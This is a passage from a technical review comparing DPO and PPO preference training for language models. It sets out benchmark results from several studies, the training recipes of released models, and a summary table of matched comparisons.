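| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| DPO on the model's own programs, labelled by the tests | 3.2% |
| PPO, rewarded by the tests | 22.4% |

DPO with new programs also had accurate test results to learn from, yet it scored zero, far worse than the model before preference training. New information alone therefore does not explain PPO's success. But a score of zero suggests that DPO had broken the model, and many of its programs were meaningless. The result therefore gives little indication of how a well-tuned DPO run would compare with PPO.

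PPO could also fail. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the researchers' first version of PPO solved 18.0%, down from 38.6% before training. They raised this to 44.4% by normalising the training signal, using larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. That 26-point gain was larger than the finished version's 10-point lead over DPO trained on the model's own programs, so a developer who had stopped at the first version would have concluded that DPO was better.

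### Where direct training won

PPO's sensitivity to its settings helps explain the original DPO results. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the Reddit summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. When people compared the two directly, they preferred DPO's summaries in 58% of 272 responses. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

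In this comparison, PPO used a reward model trained on human preferences, along with extra unlabeled Reddit posts. PPO had enough information, so either the reward model was poor or PPO used it poorly.

DPO's best win rate on summaries was higher than PPO's and also higher than that of best-of-N, which uses the reward model but not PPO. This suggests that PPO wasn't the only reason the reward-model methods did worse, and that the reward model could not pick out summaries much better than DPO's, although best-of-N is also limited by the quality of its candidates. Shi and colleagues later proved that DPO can do better when the reward model is too limited to express people's preferences.

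They also trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier itself. A weak reward model can't explain that result, so the fault must lie in how PPO optimised the reward. The researchers had even adjusted one version of PPO to improve its performance.

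For dialogue, DPO did about as well as using a reward model to choose the best of 128 answers. The PPO model in that test came from another source and never beat the untrained base model, so its poor performance is weak evidence about PPO in general.

These results are good evidence that DPO can beat a particular PPO pipeline. Rafailov and colleagues didn't tune DPO much, so extra tuning didn't bias the comparison in its favour. The results don't show that DPO would beat online DPO with a good reward model, a comparison that Swamy and colleagues later made on the same kind of summaries.

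Changing the prompts used in training can also hurt results when the reward model is weak. Ivison and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse maths results when PPO used maths prompts from other sources, perhaps because it couldn't judge the answers well. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the benchmark's own training set, accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 46% to 62%.

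### What released models use

Developers have released strong models trained by each route:

| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
| Direct training | Tülu 2, Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct, OffSeeker |
| Learned reward model and PPO | InstructGPT, Llama 2 Chat |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, along with other training | Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1 |

Ivison and colleagues list the direct-training models other than OffSeeker among DPO's successes. In 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* contrasted these models with ChatGPT and Claude, which it described as trained with PPO. It observed that DPO tended to do better on academic benchmarks, while the most successful applications used PPO.

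More recent recipes often mix the approaches. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's developers used GRPO on tasks with checkable answers and also trained the model on tasks without them. Lanchantin and colleagues also cite Tülu 3 for a method for turning numerical scores into preference pairs.

*OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent, a model that works through long tasks in many steps. Its developers chose DPO because online reinforcement learning is expensive for such agents. They first fine-tuned the model, then had it attempt each task several times. An evaluator scored the attempts, and the developers paired each of the two best with each of the two worst, giving four preference pairs per task. After removing pairs with tied scores, they had about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

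This is direct training, but it differs greatly from fitting a model to old human labels, because the model wrote its own training answers and the evaluator gave them new scores. Readers therefore can't learn much from the label "DPO" in a recipe about whether the developers used fresh answers or new information.

Published recipes are weak evidence on this question because they differ in many other ways. Some developers collect new labels as the model improves, while others use a fixed set. Starting checkpoints, prompts and the amount of tuning also vary. Such choices can matter a lot. When Ivison and colleagues added maths and coding prompts to PPO with Llama 3 and the 70-billion-parameter reward model, the average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9. That drop is almost nine times PPO's lead over DPO in the comparison with the smaller reward model.

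The order of the stages matters too. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model with online DPO on chat, using a learned reward model, and on maths, using program-checked rewards. They tried both orders as well as mixing the two:

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
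| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Every run used the same loss and starting model, yet the two orders differ by 21 points on Math500. If two companies had released these models, an observer might easily have attributed the difference to different training algorithms.

Cost also affects which method a developer chooses. DPO is cheaper, so a small team may prefer it even if PPO would give a slightly better model. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs for training and another 8 just to generate answers. A company that can afford PPO can probably also afford more labels and more experiments, so a method's popularity among successful models doesn't show how it would perform with everything else equal.

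### The comparisons side by side

The table includes the matched experiment by Swamy and colleagues for comparison. The second column shows whether both sides relied on one fixed set of preference pairs, and the third shows whether the online side had another source of information about which answers are good. The gap sizes can't be compared directly because the studies use different tests and judges.

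| Study and task | Fixed preference data? | New information for the online side? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Yes | No | Online DPO ahead by about 6 points |
| Tang and colleagues, four datasets | Yes | No | Online ahead on all four, only slightly on two |
| Tajwar and colleagues, answer length | Yes | No | Online DPO ahead on two tasks, about equal on one |
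| Ivison and colleagues, 11 benchmarks | Yes | No | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Ivison and colleagues, 70-billion-parameter reward model | Yes | Yes, from a larger checkpoint | PPO ahead by 1.8 points on UltraFeedback |
| *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, dialogue | Yes | No new human labels | PPO preferred 42% to 30%, with 28% ties |
| *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, CodeContests | No | Yes, from program tests | PPO 22.4%, DPO 0.0% |
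| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Yes | No new labels, but extra prompts | DPO ahead, 61% to 57% |
| Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews with the true reward | No | Yes, from the true reward | DPO ahead at equal KL divergence |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | Offline side only | Yes, scores for new answers | Online DPO ahead by 23.4 points on AlpacaEval |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, maths | Offline side only | Some, from newly solved problems | Online DPO ahead by 5.0 points on Math500 |
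| *CroCo*, several languages | Offline side only | Yes, scores for new answers | Offline DPO ahead, with a peak gain of about 0.6 against at most 0.2 |
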